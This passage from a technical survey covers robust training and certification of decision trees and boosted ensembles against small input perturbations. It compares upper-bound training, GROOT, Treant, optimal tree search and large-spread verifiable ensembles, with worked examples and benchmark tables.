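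The objective is also stricter than necessary. If all the worst-case margins are positive, the correct class always has a positive score and the others always have negative ones, so the prediction can't change. But the prediction is also safe when several scores are positive, as long as the correct class's score stays highest. Andriushchenko and Hein chose this scheme partly for its simplicity, and found that without robust training it performed about as well as XGBoost's multi-class models.

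### An upper bound against an attack

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the robust loss, because the attack may miss the worst change to the input. The true robust loss can therefore be much higher than 0.1 even when training reduces this lower bound to 0.1, whereas reducing an upper bound to 0.1 guarantees that the true robust loss is at most 0.1. Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that adversarial training should not be used for boosted trees when a tight, tractable upper bound is available.

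The argument depends on the upper bound being tight. For the depth-four trees trained on the tree-wise bound, the bound on the robust test error exceeded the exact value by at most 0.5 percentage points on all eight two-class datasets. Neural networks trained for provable guarantees, however, usually have lower accuracy, with and without an attack, than adversarially trained networks.

The thresholds help to explain why the bound is so tight on handwritten digits. More than 80% of the pixels are either 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a 0 only to 0.3 and lower a 1 only to 0.7. Almost all the thresholds in the model trained on the bound to distinguish 2s from 6s lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so changes to those pixels rarely affect any tree. This leaves few cases where two trees require conflicting changes. The ordinary and adversarially trained models, by contrast, often split close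 to 0 or 1.

Andriushchenko and Hein tested the argument with the same random search as for stumps, which they call the cube attack. In each step, the attack selects each feature with probability one half, pushes each selected feature towards one end of its allowed range, and keeps the new input only if the margin falls. During training, they ran ten steps per boosting round and fitted each new tree to equal numbers of clean and attacked points. They chose the number of trees using held-out data and computed exact robust errors with a MILP solver. The table shows the results for trees of depth four.

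| Dataset | Attack: test error | Attack: robust error | Attack: trees | Bound: test error | Bound: robust error | Bound: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0% | 27.0% | 3 | 0.7% | 6.6% | 46 |
| Diabetes | 26.6% | 46.8% | 1 | 27.3% | 35.7% | 9 |
| Non-coding RNA | 10.9% | 24.8% | 2 | 6.9% | 21.3% | 36 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 5 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 126 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 2.3% | 15.1% | 6 | 0.7% | 3.8% | 88 |
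| Sandals and sneakers | 5.5% | 14.1% | 12 | 3.6% | 8.0% | 128 |
| Traffic signs, 100 and roadworks | 1.0% | 8.4% | 40 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 105 |
| Traffic signs, 30 and 70 | 16.2% | 26.7% | 26 | 13.8% | 20.9% | 148 |

Training on the bound gave a lower robust error on all eight datasets with trees of depth two, four and eight. At depth four, it also gave a lower ordinary test error on five of the datasets. On the traffic signs for 100 and roadworks, adversarial training did worse than no robust training, which gave a robust error of 6.0%.

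On the same traffic sign data, someone who relied on the cube attack alone would have chosen the less robust model. At depth eight, the attack raised the error of the adversarially trained model to 6.1% and that of the model trained on the bound to 10.5%, but their exact robust errors were 13.3% and 10.6%, respectively.

### Would a stronger attack close the gap?

Ten steps of random search is a weak attack. Even with 20 steps, the cube attack raised the error of ordinary trees on the digits 1 and 5 to only 59.1%, while the exact robust error was 90.7%. A stronger attack might therefore have produced better training points.

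But a weak attack can't be the whole explanation. On the adversarially trained model for 2s and 6s, 15.1% of test images were not robust, and the 20-step attack found all of them. Training had therefore left vulnerabilities that were easy to find.

Part of the problem is that the attack targets the existing ensemble F, and the algorithm then adds a tree f that changes where the worst inputs are. Even a perfect attack on F therefore gives only a lower bound on the robust loss of F + f. In the first round there is no ensemble to attack. As Andriushchenko and Hein describe the attack's search, it accepts only changes that lower the margin. Against a model that returns zero everywhere, it would return the clean points, and the first tree would be an ordinary tree. The adversarially trained diabetes model in the table consists of a single tree, so it may in effect have had no adversarial training,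 and a stronger attack would not have changed that. Training on the upper bound accounts for the new tree's worst case from the first split.

Andriushchenko and Hein leave open whether there is a better way to use attacks with boosting, or whether adversarial training is unsuitable for models built in stages. For stumps, they got non-trivial robustness from it only with a small shrinkage parameter, and used 0.1. This fits the explanation above, since a smaller step changes the ensemble less before the next attack.

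Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, tried another way of combining the two. Since the possible thresholds come from the training data, they divide each feature's range into finitely many intervals, and one representative input per combination of intervals is enough to cover every possible change. The method then minimises

ln(e^(ℓ_1) + e^(ℓ_2) + … + e^(ℓ_m))

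where ℓ_1 to ℓ_m are the losses at a training point's m representatives. This expression is smooth, which gradient boosting requires, and exceeds the largest loss by at most ln m. Despite the name "adversarial training", the method therefore minimises an upper bound on the robust loss.

They tested it on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year when an attacker can falsify details such as working hours. Under the strongest attack, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.658, compared with 0.630 for ordinary boosting and 0.626 for the adversarial boosting of Kantchelian and colleagues. The attacker could alter only the records of people in the lower income group, so adversarial boosting added many extra examples of that group and learned to predict it too often. The result supports the view that it matters how the attacked points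 are used, but it comes from one dataset, with an attack that is not an ℓ∞ ball, and includes no comparison with the tree-wise bound. The number of representatives also multiplies with every feature the attacker can change.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) approximates the worst case within each split. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) replaces this approximation with a greedy search, which found a worse case for at least 88% of the candidate splits on each of four datasets. On average, the changes needed to flip a prediction were 1.25 times as large for the resulting boosted trees as for those trained with the approximation. This is indirect evidence that a stronger simulated attacker can help, although the improvement on the digits 2 and 6 was only 6%, and some of the models were trained with a different ε.

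Guo and colleagues left adversarial boosting out of their comparison because it targets changes to a few features. They compared the 2019 bound-trained trees with GROOT, a random forest that chooses splits by how mixed the labels could become under attack. They prove that this criterion amounts to minimising a lower bound on a robust squared loss. The bound-trained trees had higher robust accuracy on all six image tasks that they finished. GROOT was ahead on five of the nine tabular datasets, by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison also mixes forests with boosting, and the researchers limited the depth of the bound-trained trees to eight. Still, it gives little reason to expect that training on an upper bound will always beat training on a good lower bound on tabular data.

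## Other ways to choose robust splits

Andriushchenko and Hein train trees to minimise an upper bound on the robust loss. Other methods stay closer to ordinary tree learning. They use a standard measure of split quality, or a count of errors, but assume an attacker can move the training points near the threshold. They differ in which worst case they optimise, whether they compute it exactly, and what they guarantee about the finished tree.

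An attacker can put a point on either side of a threshold b on feature j if the point's value x_j lies within ε of b. Such points are movable at that threshold, and the others are fixed.

### Attacking the score of a split

Chen and colleagues start from any score S that a tree learner maximises, such as information gain. They replace it with its lowest value over all placements of the movable points:

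RS(j, b) = min over placements of S(left, right)

The learner picks the split with the highest RS. With m movable points there are 2^m placements, so Chen and colleagues try only four. The movable points stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. For boosted trees, S is the score from XGBoost:

S = ½ [g_L²/(h_L + λ) + g_R²/(h_R + λ) − (g_L + g_R)²/(h_L + h_R + λ)] − γ

Here g_L and h_L are the sums of the loss's first and second derivatives over the points on the left, g_R and h_R are the same sums for the right, and λ and γ are regularisation constants. Checking the four cases takes constant time per threshold, but the true worst case may not be among them, and then the split looks better than it is.

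The exact problem is much smaller when the score depends only on how many points of each class land on each side. With 15 movable points of each class there are about a billion placements but only 16 × 16 = 256 different counts. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, go further and give a formula for the worst case. Their method, GROOT, uses the Gini impurity, which is 0 for a group with one label and 0.5 for an even mix of two. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better. If a positive and c negative points are on the left, and a′ and c′ on the right, out of N in total, the score is

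S = (2/N) · [ac/(a + c) + a′c′/(a′ + c′)]

The attacker chooses how many movable points of each class go left to maximise S. The maximum occurs where the same fraction of each class goes left, because both sides then have the same class mix as the whole node and the split does not help separate the classes. These solutions form a line, and GROOT picks the solution that moves the fewest data points, then rounds it to whole numbers.

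If that point requires more movable points than exist, GROOT clips it to the allowed range, which can miss the maximum. For example, suppose the fixed points are four positives and one negative on the left and three positives and one negative on the right, and five movable negatives start on the left. Clipping keeps four of the movable negatives on the left, for a score of 0.489, but keeping three there gives 0.5.

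The formula makes each candidate split quick to score, so training takes O(n log n) time for n points, as with ordinary trees. Users can also set a separate limit for each feature and direction, restrict the attack to one class, or assume that only a fraction of attackers try to evade the model.

### Attacking the loss

Chen and colleagues' rule and GROOT both let the attacker move first. The score then assumes the best leaf values for the data after the move. In reality the tree comes first and the attacker responds to it, which is worse for the tree:

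max over moves of (min over leaf values of the loss) ≤ min over leaf values of (max over moves of the loss)

The left side is therefore only a lower bound on the quantity of interest, which explains Guo and colleagues' result about GROOT's criterion.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, put the two steps in the right order. For each candidate split, Treant chooses the leaf values v_l and v_r that minimise

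Σ over fixed left points of ℓ(v_l, y) + Σ over fixed right points of ℓ(v_r, y) + Σ over movable points of max{ℓ(v_l, y), ℓ(v_r, y)}

For a convex loss ℓ the whole expression is convex, so a numerical solver finds the minimum without listing placements.

Treant's attacker has a budget and changes features according to rules, each with a cost. In the census experiment, for instance, presenting an occupation as "other service" costs 1 unit, and adding up to four hours to the working week costs 100. For each training point, the algorithm records how much the attacker has spent to bring it to the current node, and it considers only changes that fit within the remaining budget when choosing the next split. It records these costs but not distances, so it never tests an attackable feature twice on the same path.

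Guo and colleagues drop smooth losses and count the training points that an attacker can get misclassified. Splitting a leaf into children with labels v_l and v_r gives the count

Σ_i max{1[v_l ≠ y_i]·l_i, 1[v_r ≠ y_i]·r_i, K_i}

where l_i and r_i are 1 if point i can reach the left or right child. K_i is 1 if some other leaf within reach of the point already has the wrong label. The algorithm tries all four pairs of labels at every threshold, updating the counts in constant time, and splits only if the total falls.

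### Two rules on the same data

Take 22 training points in five groups, with ε = 0.1 and a maximum depth of two:

| Group | Points | Label | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A single leaf that always answers +1 gets the seven negative points wrong, attacked or not.

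The Gini impurity of the whole set is 0.434. Splitting x_1 at 0.5 leaves only group 3 movable. The exact worst case puts all three of that group's points on the right, which leaves nine positives and two negatives on the left and six positives and five negatives on the right. The score is then 0.397. Splitting x_2 at 0.5 makes groups 4 and 5 movable, and the attacker can place them to bring the score back to 0.434. Chen and colleagues' four placements, applied to the same impurity, would give 0.430. At every other threshold, one side has no fixed points, so the attacker can empty it. The worst-case Gini rule therefore splits x_1 at 0.5.

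GROOT then passes each movable point only to the child it falls in under the worst case. The left child receives groups 1 and 2, and a split of x_2 at 0.5 separates them perfectly. The right child receives groups 3, 4 and 5. No further split helps there, so it becomes a leaf with the majority label, +1.

But an attacker can still move group 3 left, into the new leaf labelled −1. The second split protects the two points of group 2 but exposes the three of group 3, so the number of points an attacker can cause to be misclassified rises from seven to eight.

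Guo and colleagues' rule doesn't split at all, because no threshold and pair of labels at the root brings the count below seven. But a better tree exists. It has the same two splits as the Gini tree, with the right leaf labelled −1 instead of +1:

| Tree | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf (Guo and colleagues' rule) | 7 | 7 |
| Two splits, right leaf +1 (worst-case Gini) | 5 | 8 |
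| Two splits, right leaf −1 | 6 | 6 |

No classifier of any kind could make fewer than six errors under attack. The boxes around groups 2 and 3 overlap, as do those around 3 and 5, and groups 4 and 5 are in the same place. An attacker can therefore make any classifier get at least one group in each of these pairs wrong, and the total number of errors is smallest when the misclassified groups are 3 and 4.

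### Why the best split at a node can be wrong for the tree

When the Gini rule refines a branch, it ignores the points that an attacker can bring back to it, a mistake that Andriushchenko and Hein repair by pruning. Treant prevents this mistake by adding constraints as the tree grows. If the attacker's best move was to send a point right, later splits may not make sending it left more damaging. In Treant's example with seven points, the first robust split has a squared loss under attack of 3.7. An unconstrained second split raises the loss to 3.75, because the attacker now does more harm by leaving one point on the left. With the constraint, the second split uses slightly different leaf values and lowers the loss to 3. However, the constraints also limit which trees Treant can choose.

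In Guo and colleagues' rule, K_i serves this purpose. It also lets the algorithm ignore points that already count as errors. If the tree above had started with +1 on the left and −1 on the right, group 3 would already count as wrong, so the second split could correct group 2 without adding errors and reach the optimum of six. But the first split alone has eight errors, and the rule accepts only splits that reduce the count from seven. A method that looks only one step ahead can therefore miss the optimum, even when it computes every step exactly.

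### Searching over whole trees

Optimal methods minimise the same count over all trees of a given depth:

min over trees of Σ_i max over reachable leaves q of 1[label of q ≠ y_i]

ROCT, a method from 2021, expresses this problem as either a mixed-integer linear program or a MaxSAT problem, where the goal is to find an assignment that satisfies as many logical clauses as possible, and uses a general solver. *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, replaces the solver with a direct search.

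Dynamic programming works well for ordinary optimal trees. After a split, the two branches have separate training points, so an algorithm can solve each branch once, store the result and add the errors. An attacker can move some points into either branch, so the branches can no longer be solved separately. In the example, the number of errors added by labelling a left leaf −1 depends on whether group 3 is already misclassified on the right, because a point that is wrong in both branches must count only once. Demirören therefore uses branch and bound, without stored subproblems.

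The search only needs to try thresholds at the right-hand ends of the points' intervals, x_i + ε, which halves ROCT's list of candidates. Moving the threshold to the next candidate reduces the number of errors by at most one, so the search can also skip candidates that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. If the best tree with a given root threshold makes 12 more errors than that tree, the search can skip the next 12 thresholds.

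Demirören tested the methods on eight tabular datasets with three values of ε each, a tree depth of two and a time limit of 30 minutes. The MILP version of ROCT ran out of time on 21 of the 24 problems, and the MaxSAT version on six. The new search, RobTree, finished all 24. On the banknote data at ε = 0.09, RobTree took 6 seconds and MaxSAT took 1,354. RobTree still took between about three and twelve minutes on the wine data, which has 6,497 samples.

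The gain in robustness was smaller than the gain in speed. The optimal trees had an average robust accuracy of 73.3% on the training data and GROOT's had 70.9%, although GROOT found an optimal tree in only two cases. MaxSAT also averaged 73.3%, so it had usually found a tree as good as the best one and spent the remaining time trying to prove that the tree was optimal. Demirören also points to an algorithm that relabels the leaves of a finished tree, and the Gini tree in the example needs no other repair.

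### What the training objective guarantees

| Method | Worst case it optimises | How it computes the worst case | What follows about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Lowest split score | Four placements | No bound |
| GROOT | Highest Gini impurity | Formula with rounding and clipping | No upper bound |
| Treant | Largest loss under the attacker's rules | Numerical optimisation | The loss under attack does not rise as the tree grows |
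| Guo and colleagues, one tree | Number of points an attacker can get wrong | Exactly | The exact number |
| ROCT and RobTree | The same number, over all trees of a fixed depth | Exactly | The smallest possible number, if the search finishes |

None of these objectives certifies a new input. Certifying a single tree takes little compute whichever method grew it, but certifying an ensemble still requires the tree-wise bound or an exact verifier.

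Guo and colleagues' boosting method, PRAdaBoost, bounds the robust training error of a whole ensemble. Let e be the weighted share of training points that an attacker can make the newest tree misclassify. Giving that tree the best weight, ½ ln((1 − e)/e), multiplies the bound on the robust exponential loss by 2√(e(1 − e)). If e were 0.4 in every round, this factor would be 0.98, and after 100 rounds at most 13% of the training points could be vulnerable. The bound shrinks in every round only if each new tree has e below one half, and such a tree may not exist. In the 22-point example, at least 27% of the points are vulnerable under any model, so e could not stay at 0.4 for 100 rounds.

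### Reported robustness, and where the papers disagree

Chen and colleagues report the average distance to the nearest counterexample instead of robust accuracy at a fixed ε. For single trees, their rule raised the exact distance from 0.173 to 0.463 on breast-cancer data and from 0.060 to 0.203 on diabetes data. For 1,000 boosted trees on the digits 2 and 6, the distance rose from 0.064 to 0.315 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the non-coding RNA data, the distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

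Calzavara and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' models were much weaker. The table gives each method's accuracy under the strongest attack they allowed, when trained to resist that attacker.

| Dataset | Always answering the larger class | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | Forest of Treant trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 75% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Wine quality | 63% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 72.8% |
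| Credit-card default | 78% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.9% |

A model that always predicts the larger class can't be attacked, so that class's share of the data is the natural baseline for robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues' models fall below it on all three datasets. They also do worse than adversarial boosting, which Chen and colleagues had criticised. This may be partly because the attacker's rules mostly push a feature in one direction, while Chen and colleagues designed their method for a symmetric ball. Calzavara and colleagues also trained adversarial boosting on a stronger attack than the original used.

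Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth four on 14 tabular datasets. With a symmetric attack of ε = 0.1, the gap between the robust methods nearly disappeared. Averaged over their results, robust accuracy was 76.9% for GROOT, 76.6% for Treant, 74.9% for Chen and colleagues' rule and 55.9% for ordinary trees. GROOT trained about 100 times faster than Treant.

That attack was probably very weak on some of the datasets. On the diabetes data, the ordinary tree kept an accuracy of 72.0% at an ε of 0.1. Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted trees kept only 44.8% at an ε of 0.05, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. This suggests that Vos and Verwer left the measurements in their original units, where changing a blood-sugar reading by 0.1 is negligible. On the banknote data, at a nominal ε of 0.1, GROOT's robust accuracy was 94.3% in Vos and Verwer's experiment but 54.1% in Guo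 and colleagues', which used scaled features.

Guo and colleagues ran the widest comparison with boosting, on 18 datasets. These are some of their robust accuracies, with the share of the larger class for comparison:

| Dataset | ε | Larger class | Boosting, Chen and colleagues | GROOT forest | Boosting on the upper bound | Guo and colleagues, one tree | PRAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
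| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 65.0% | 70.3% | 88.4% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 65.1% | 45.6% | 65.8% | 62.8% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Ionosphere | 0.2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 78.7% | 77.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Banknotes | 0.1 | 55.5% | 44.3% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 63.3% | 10.7% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.4 | about 50% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
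| CIFAR-10, classes 0 and 5 | 0.1 | 50% | 31.4% | 52.6% | no result | 68.8% | 69.1% |

On the wine data, no method clearly beats always predicting the same class, so the ranking means little. The differences on diabetes are also small, given that results vary by about three points between runs. Across all 18 datasets, PRAdaBoost averaged 79.2% and Guo and colleagues' single tree averaged 78.0%. Boosting therefore added little on most of these tasks, and it loses the easy exact certification of a single tree. It helped more on handwritten digits.

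Guo and colleagues compare PRAdaBoost with boosting on the upper bound and count it as significantly better on nine datasets, level on seven and worse on two. Three of the nine wins appear to be the colour-image tasks that the older method did not finish. Counting unfinished runs as wins for the other method affects the comparison with Treant even more, because Treant finished only five of the 18 datasets. Guo and colleagues' single tree has 16 wins over Treant in the tally, but on those five datasets it has three wins, one tie and one loss.

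Optimal trees did poorly in the same experiments. ROCT, limited to 30 minutes and a depth of four, averaged 73.4%, and on the spam data it reached only 48.1%, compared with 72.3% for GROOT. This is odd, since ROCT started from a GROOT tree. The depth limit may be partly responsible, as GROOT had none. Demirören also found that starting the MILP version from a GROOT tree made little visible difference to its best solution, which ROCT's developers attributed to the implementation.

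The lack of a depth limit may have hurt GROOT's results elsewhere. Its single trees scored 48.5% on CIFAR-10 classes 0 and 5, lower than always predicting the same class would. Guo and colleagues show that GROOT's robust training error on this task sometimes rose as the tree gained leaves, as it does in the 22-point example. A shallow tree has fewer splits at which this can happen.

### Robustness among equally accurate trees

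Many different trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Hsu, Chen and colleagues study the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best, typically one to three percentage points.

The sparse trees in such a set can respond very differently to the same altered inputs. An attack designed for one tree may fail against another that relies on different features, so an operator who detects the attack can switch trees without retraining. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, accuracy under attack rose with the diversity of the available trees. This protection is weaker than certified robustness, because an attacker who knows which tree is in use can design a new attack for it. More diverse sets also revealed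 more about the training data.

Hsu and colleagues argue that each sparse model is fragile on its own. In a rule list, which is a tree that branches on one side only, the first rule might answer "no" whenever a binary feature has a certain value. An attacker allowed one flip can then give any input that value, and so make the model misclassify every positive case. This result doesn't apply to perturbations within a small ℓ∞ ball, because a change of 0.1 can't turn a 0 into a 1.

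Sparse trees can still differ in worst-case robustness. In the 22-point example, changing one leaf label adds one ordinary error and removes two errors under attack. A separate 2026 study, which Hsu and colleagues summarise, searched the Rashomon set for individual trees that were robust, fair or stable, and found some that did as well as models trained directly for those goals. Since certifying a single tree takes little computation, choosing the most robust of many accurate trees is a practical alternative to changing the split rule.

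## Ensembles restricted so that certification stays easy

Training a forest to resist attacks doesn't necessarily make it easier to certify. In experiments by Gerlach and colleagues, forests trained with GROOT took as long to verify as ordinary forests, and about ten times as long as boosted ensembles. The models also differed in size, which may explain part of that gap. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues restricted training to ensembles that a certifier can verify exactly in polynomial time, an approach they call verifiable learning. An older restriction, to sums of stumps, has the same benefit, but the new class allows trees of any depth.

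### The large-spread condition

An ensemble is large-spread at radius ε if

|v − v′| > 2ε

whenever v and v′ are thresholds on the same feature in two different trees. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart, and trees that share no features meet the condition automatically.

In Calzavara and colleagues' vote of three trees, described earlier, the thresholds are 10, 12 and 17, and the feature can change by up to 2. The thresholds 12 and 17 are 5 apart, which is more than twice the maximum change, so no value can cross both. A value of 14 can cross only 12, a value of 16 can cross only 17, and a value of 15 can cross neither. The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close, since a value of 11 can cross either.

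### Why the trees can be attacked separately

The argument has four steps:

1. Within the ball, feature k ranges from x_k − ε to x_k + ε, an interval of length 2ε. Two thresholds inside it are at most 2ε apart, so they must belong to the same tree. At most one tree is therefore sensitive to any given feature.
2. For each tree, take the reachable leaf with the lowest value and the smallest change that leads to it. This change alters a feature only to cross one of that tree's own thresholds.
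3. No other tree has a threshold within reach on those features. The changes for different trees therefore involve different features, and none of them affects another tree's path.
4. Add up the changes for all the trees. Each feature still moves by at most ε, because at most one tree required it to move. The combined change is allowed, and it takes every tree to its lowest leaf at once.

It follows that

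G(x, y) = Σ_t (min over reachable leaves q of tree t of y·u_q)

The right side is the tree-wise bound, so under ℓ∞ this bound is exact for every input to a large-spread ensemble and still takes linear time to compute.

Trees A and B from the section on hardness violate the condition at ε = 0.1, because both compare feature 1 with 0.45, and their thresholds on feature 2 are 0.45 and 0.55. We can replace B with a tree B′ that returns −1 where feature 1 is below 0.70 and feature 2 is below 0.20, and +1.5 everywhere else. Its thresholds are 0.25 away from A's on both features, so A and B′ are large-spread.

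| Ensemble | Input | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of the other tree | Tree-wise bound | Exact worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| A and B′ | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B′ | (0.5, 0.28) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

In the last row, an attacker lowers feature 1 to 0.44 for tree A and feature 2 to 0.19 for tree B′. Feature 1 was already below 0.70 and feature 2 below 0.45, so neither change affects the other tree. The input is not robust, and the bound correctly gives −2. The condition makes the certifier exact but doesn't guarantee that the model is robust.

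### Votes, sums and other limits on the change

The 2023 method works only for forests that take a majority vote. With an odd number m of trees, an attacker has to make (m + 1)/2 of them vote wrongly. The certifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether the smallest (m + 1)/2 combined are within the limit. This works for any ℓp norm because the changes involve different features, so their sizes can be combined directly.

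*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to boosting, where the leaves store numbers. Sorting by the size of the change no longer works, because a small change may also have a small effect. In one tree from the paper, adding 1 to the first feature raises the output from 0.2 to 0.3, while adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8. Under ℓ∞ this doesn't matter, because changing one feature leaves the limits on the others unchanged. When the total change is limited, the attacker has to choose which trees to target by weighing the effect on each tree against the change it requires.

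The certifier makes this decision with a table. The entry M[i, q] is the largest harm an attacker can do to the first i trees with a total change of at most q:

M[i, q] = max{M[i − 1, q], max over leaves of tree i of (M[i − 1, q − cost] + gain)}

The gain of a leaf is how far it moves the output towards the wrong class. The size of the change needed to reach each leaf must be a whole number, which it is when the limit is on the number of changed features (ℓ0). For other norms, the certifier multiplies these sizes by a power of ten, and each extra decimal place makes the calculation take ten times as long. It can also round the sizes down and the limit up, so that it never misses an attack, though it may reject some robust inputs.

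| Limit on the change | Majority vote | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature by at most ε (ℓ∞) | O(N + m log m) | O(N) |
| At most k features (ℓ0) | O(N + m log m) | O(m · k · 2^D) |
| Total change (ℓ1, ℓ2 and so on) | O(N + m log m) | O(m · K · 2^D) |

N is the number of nodes, D the maximum depth and K the limit converted to a whole number. The last two running times for boosting are pseudo-polynomial, meaning they grow with the numerical value of the limit as well as the size of the model.

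Calzavara and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these two cases unless P = NP. Their proof uses stumps on separate features. Raising feature i by about s_i adds s_i to the output. The features may change by at most G in total, and the prediction flips when the output reaches G. An attack therefore succeeds only if some of the s_i add up to exactly G, and deciding whether they do is the NP-hard subset sum problem.

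The ℓ0 case also restricts the ensemble much more, because no two trees may share a feature. An attacker who can change a feature can set it to any value, so no distance between thresholds is large enough.

### Training a forest by moving its thresholds

Ordinary forests are far from large-spread. On the datasets in the 2023 paper, any two trees from an ordinary forest already violated the condition, because the trees kept reusing a few important features and often learned the same thresholds. Simply selecting compatible trees was therefore hopeless in practice. Finding a large-spread subset of a given size is also NP-hard. The training algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well:

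1. Train an ordinary random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and keep one tree at random.
2. From the remaining trees, pick the one with the fewest features that conflict with the trees already kept.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by a random amount, between half and one and a half times ε.
4. Repeat step 3, since moving thresholds can create new conflicts, for up to 100 or 500 passes. If conflicts remain, discard the new tree.
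5. Go back to step 2 until the forest has the required number of trees. Training fails if the supply runs out first.

To make success more likely, the algorithm can first divide the features into up to six groups, train a smaller forest on each group and merge the results. Trees from different groups can't conflict because they share no features. However, no tree can combine features from different groups.

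Training took less than 150 seconds for forests of up to 75 trees. With 101 trees and the largest ε, it took 137 seconds on handwritten digits and 1,835 seconds on a web-spam dataset.

The random shifts in step 3 ignore the labels of the training points, so they can move a threshold to where it separates the classes badly. Calzavara and colleagues tested the effect on four two-class tasks, using 70% of the data for training. The results below are for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of six, at the largest ε tested. REWEMA is a malware dataset. The ranges arise because the verifier silva could not resolve some inputs within one second.

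| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Robust accuracy rose on all four tasks, although the algorithm does not optimize for it. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the gain to the distance between thresholds, which makes it harder to change several trees' predictions at once. On web spam, however, the forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained only one point of robust accuracy. A large-spread forest of 25 shallower trees did better there, with 89% accuracy and 85% robust accuracy. Adding trees can therefore make such a forest worse, because each new tree moves more thresholds away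 from their best positions.

To explain the loss of accuracy, the researchers compared the features the forests relied on. On REWEMA, the large-spread forest relied less on a few numerical features and more on categorical ones. On web spam, it relied less on features whose values cluster near zero. This makes sense because any threshold in a wide gap between two values separates them equally well, so several trees can use such a feature without conflict. When the values are crowded together, even a small shift in the threshold puts some points on the wrong side. The pixels of handwritten digits are mostly close to 0 or 1, which probably explains why the large-spread forest lost no accuracy on them.

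Certifying the restricted ensemble on the whole digit test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory. With a limit of one minute per image, silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size, used up to 64 GB and left 190 images unresolved. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 unresolved.

### Training a boosted ensemble by excluding thresholds

Boosting allows a simpler procedure because it builds the trees one after another. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that once a tree has used a threshold v on a feature, later trees may not use any threshold within 2ε of v on that feature. The greedy learner fits each new tree as well as it can with the remaining thresholds, and the new tree can correct errors that the restriction caused in earlier trees. If too few thresholds remain, training stops early.

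The researchers trained up to 500 trees per model and tuned both kinds of ensemble for accuracy alone. They limited silva to ten seconds per input.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
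| Web spam | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy under ℓ∞, but it is less certain whether it improved robustness. On two of the three datasets, the large-spread result lies inside the range for the ordinary model, so the ordinary model could be slightly more robust. Under limits on the number of changed features or the total change, the large-spread models lost up to three points of accuracy. In one of these tests, on clothing images with a total change of 0.15, robust accuracy fell from 72% to 66%. The researchers attribute such cases to the smaller size of the large-spread model.

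Boosting also recovered most of the accuracy that the forests had lost. With 101 trees on web spam at ε = 0.0006, the boosted ensemble had 97% accuracy and 96% robust accuracy, compared with 85% and 82% for the forest. On the clothing images at ε = 0.015, the boosted ensemble's accuracy was five points higher than the forest's, but its robust accuracy was one point lower.

For the timing tests, the researchers compared their certifier on a large-spread model with silva on an ordinary boosted model of the same size, using 500 test inputs:

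| Dataset | ε | silva | Large-spread certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
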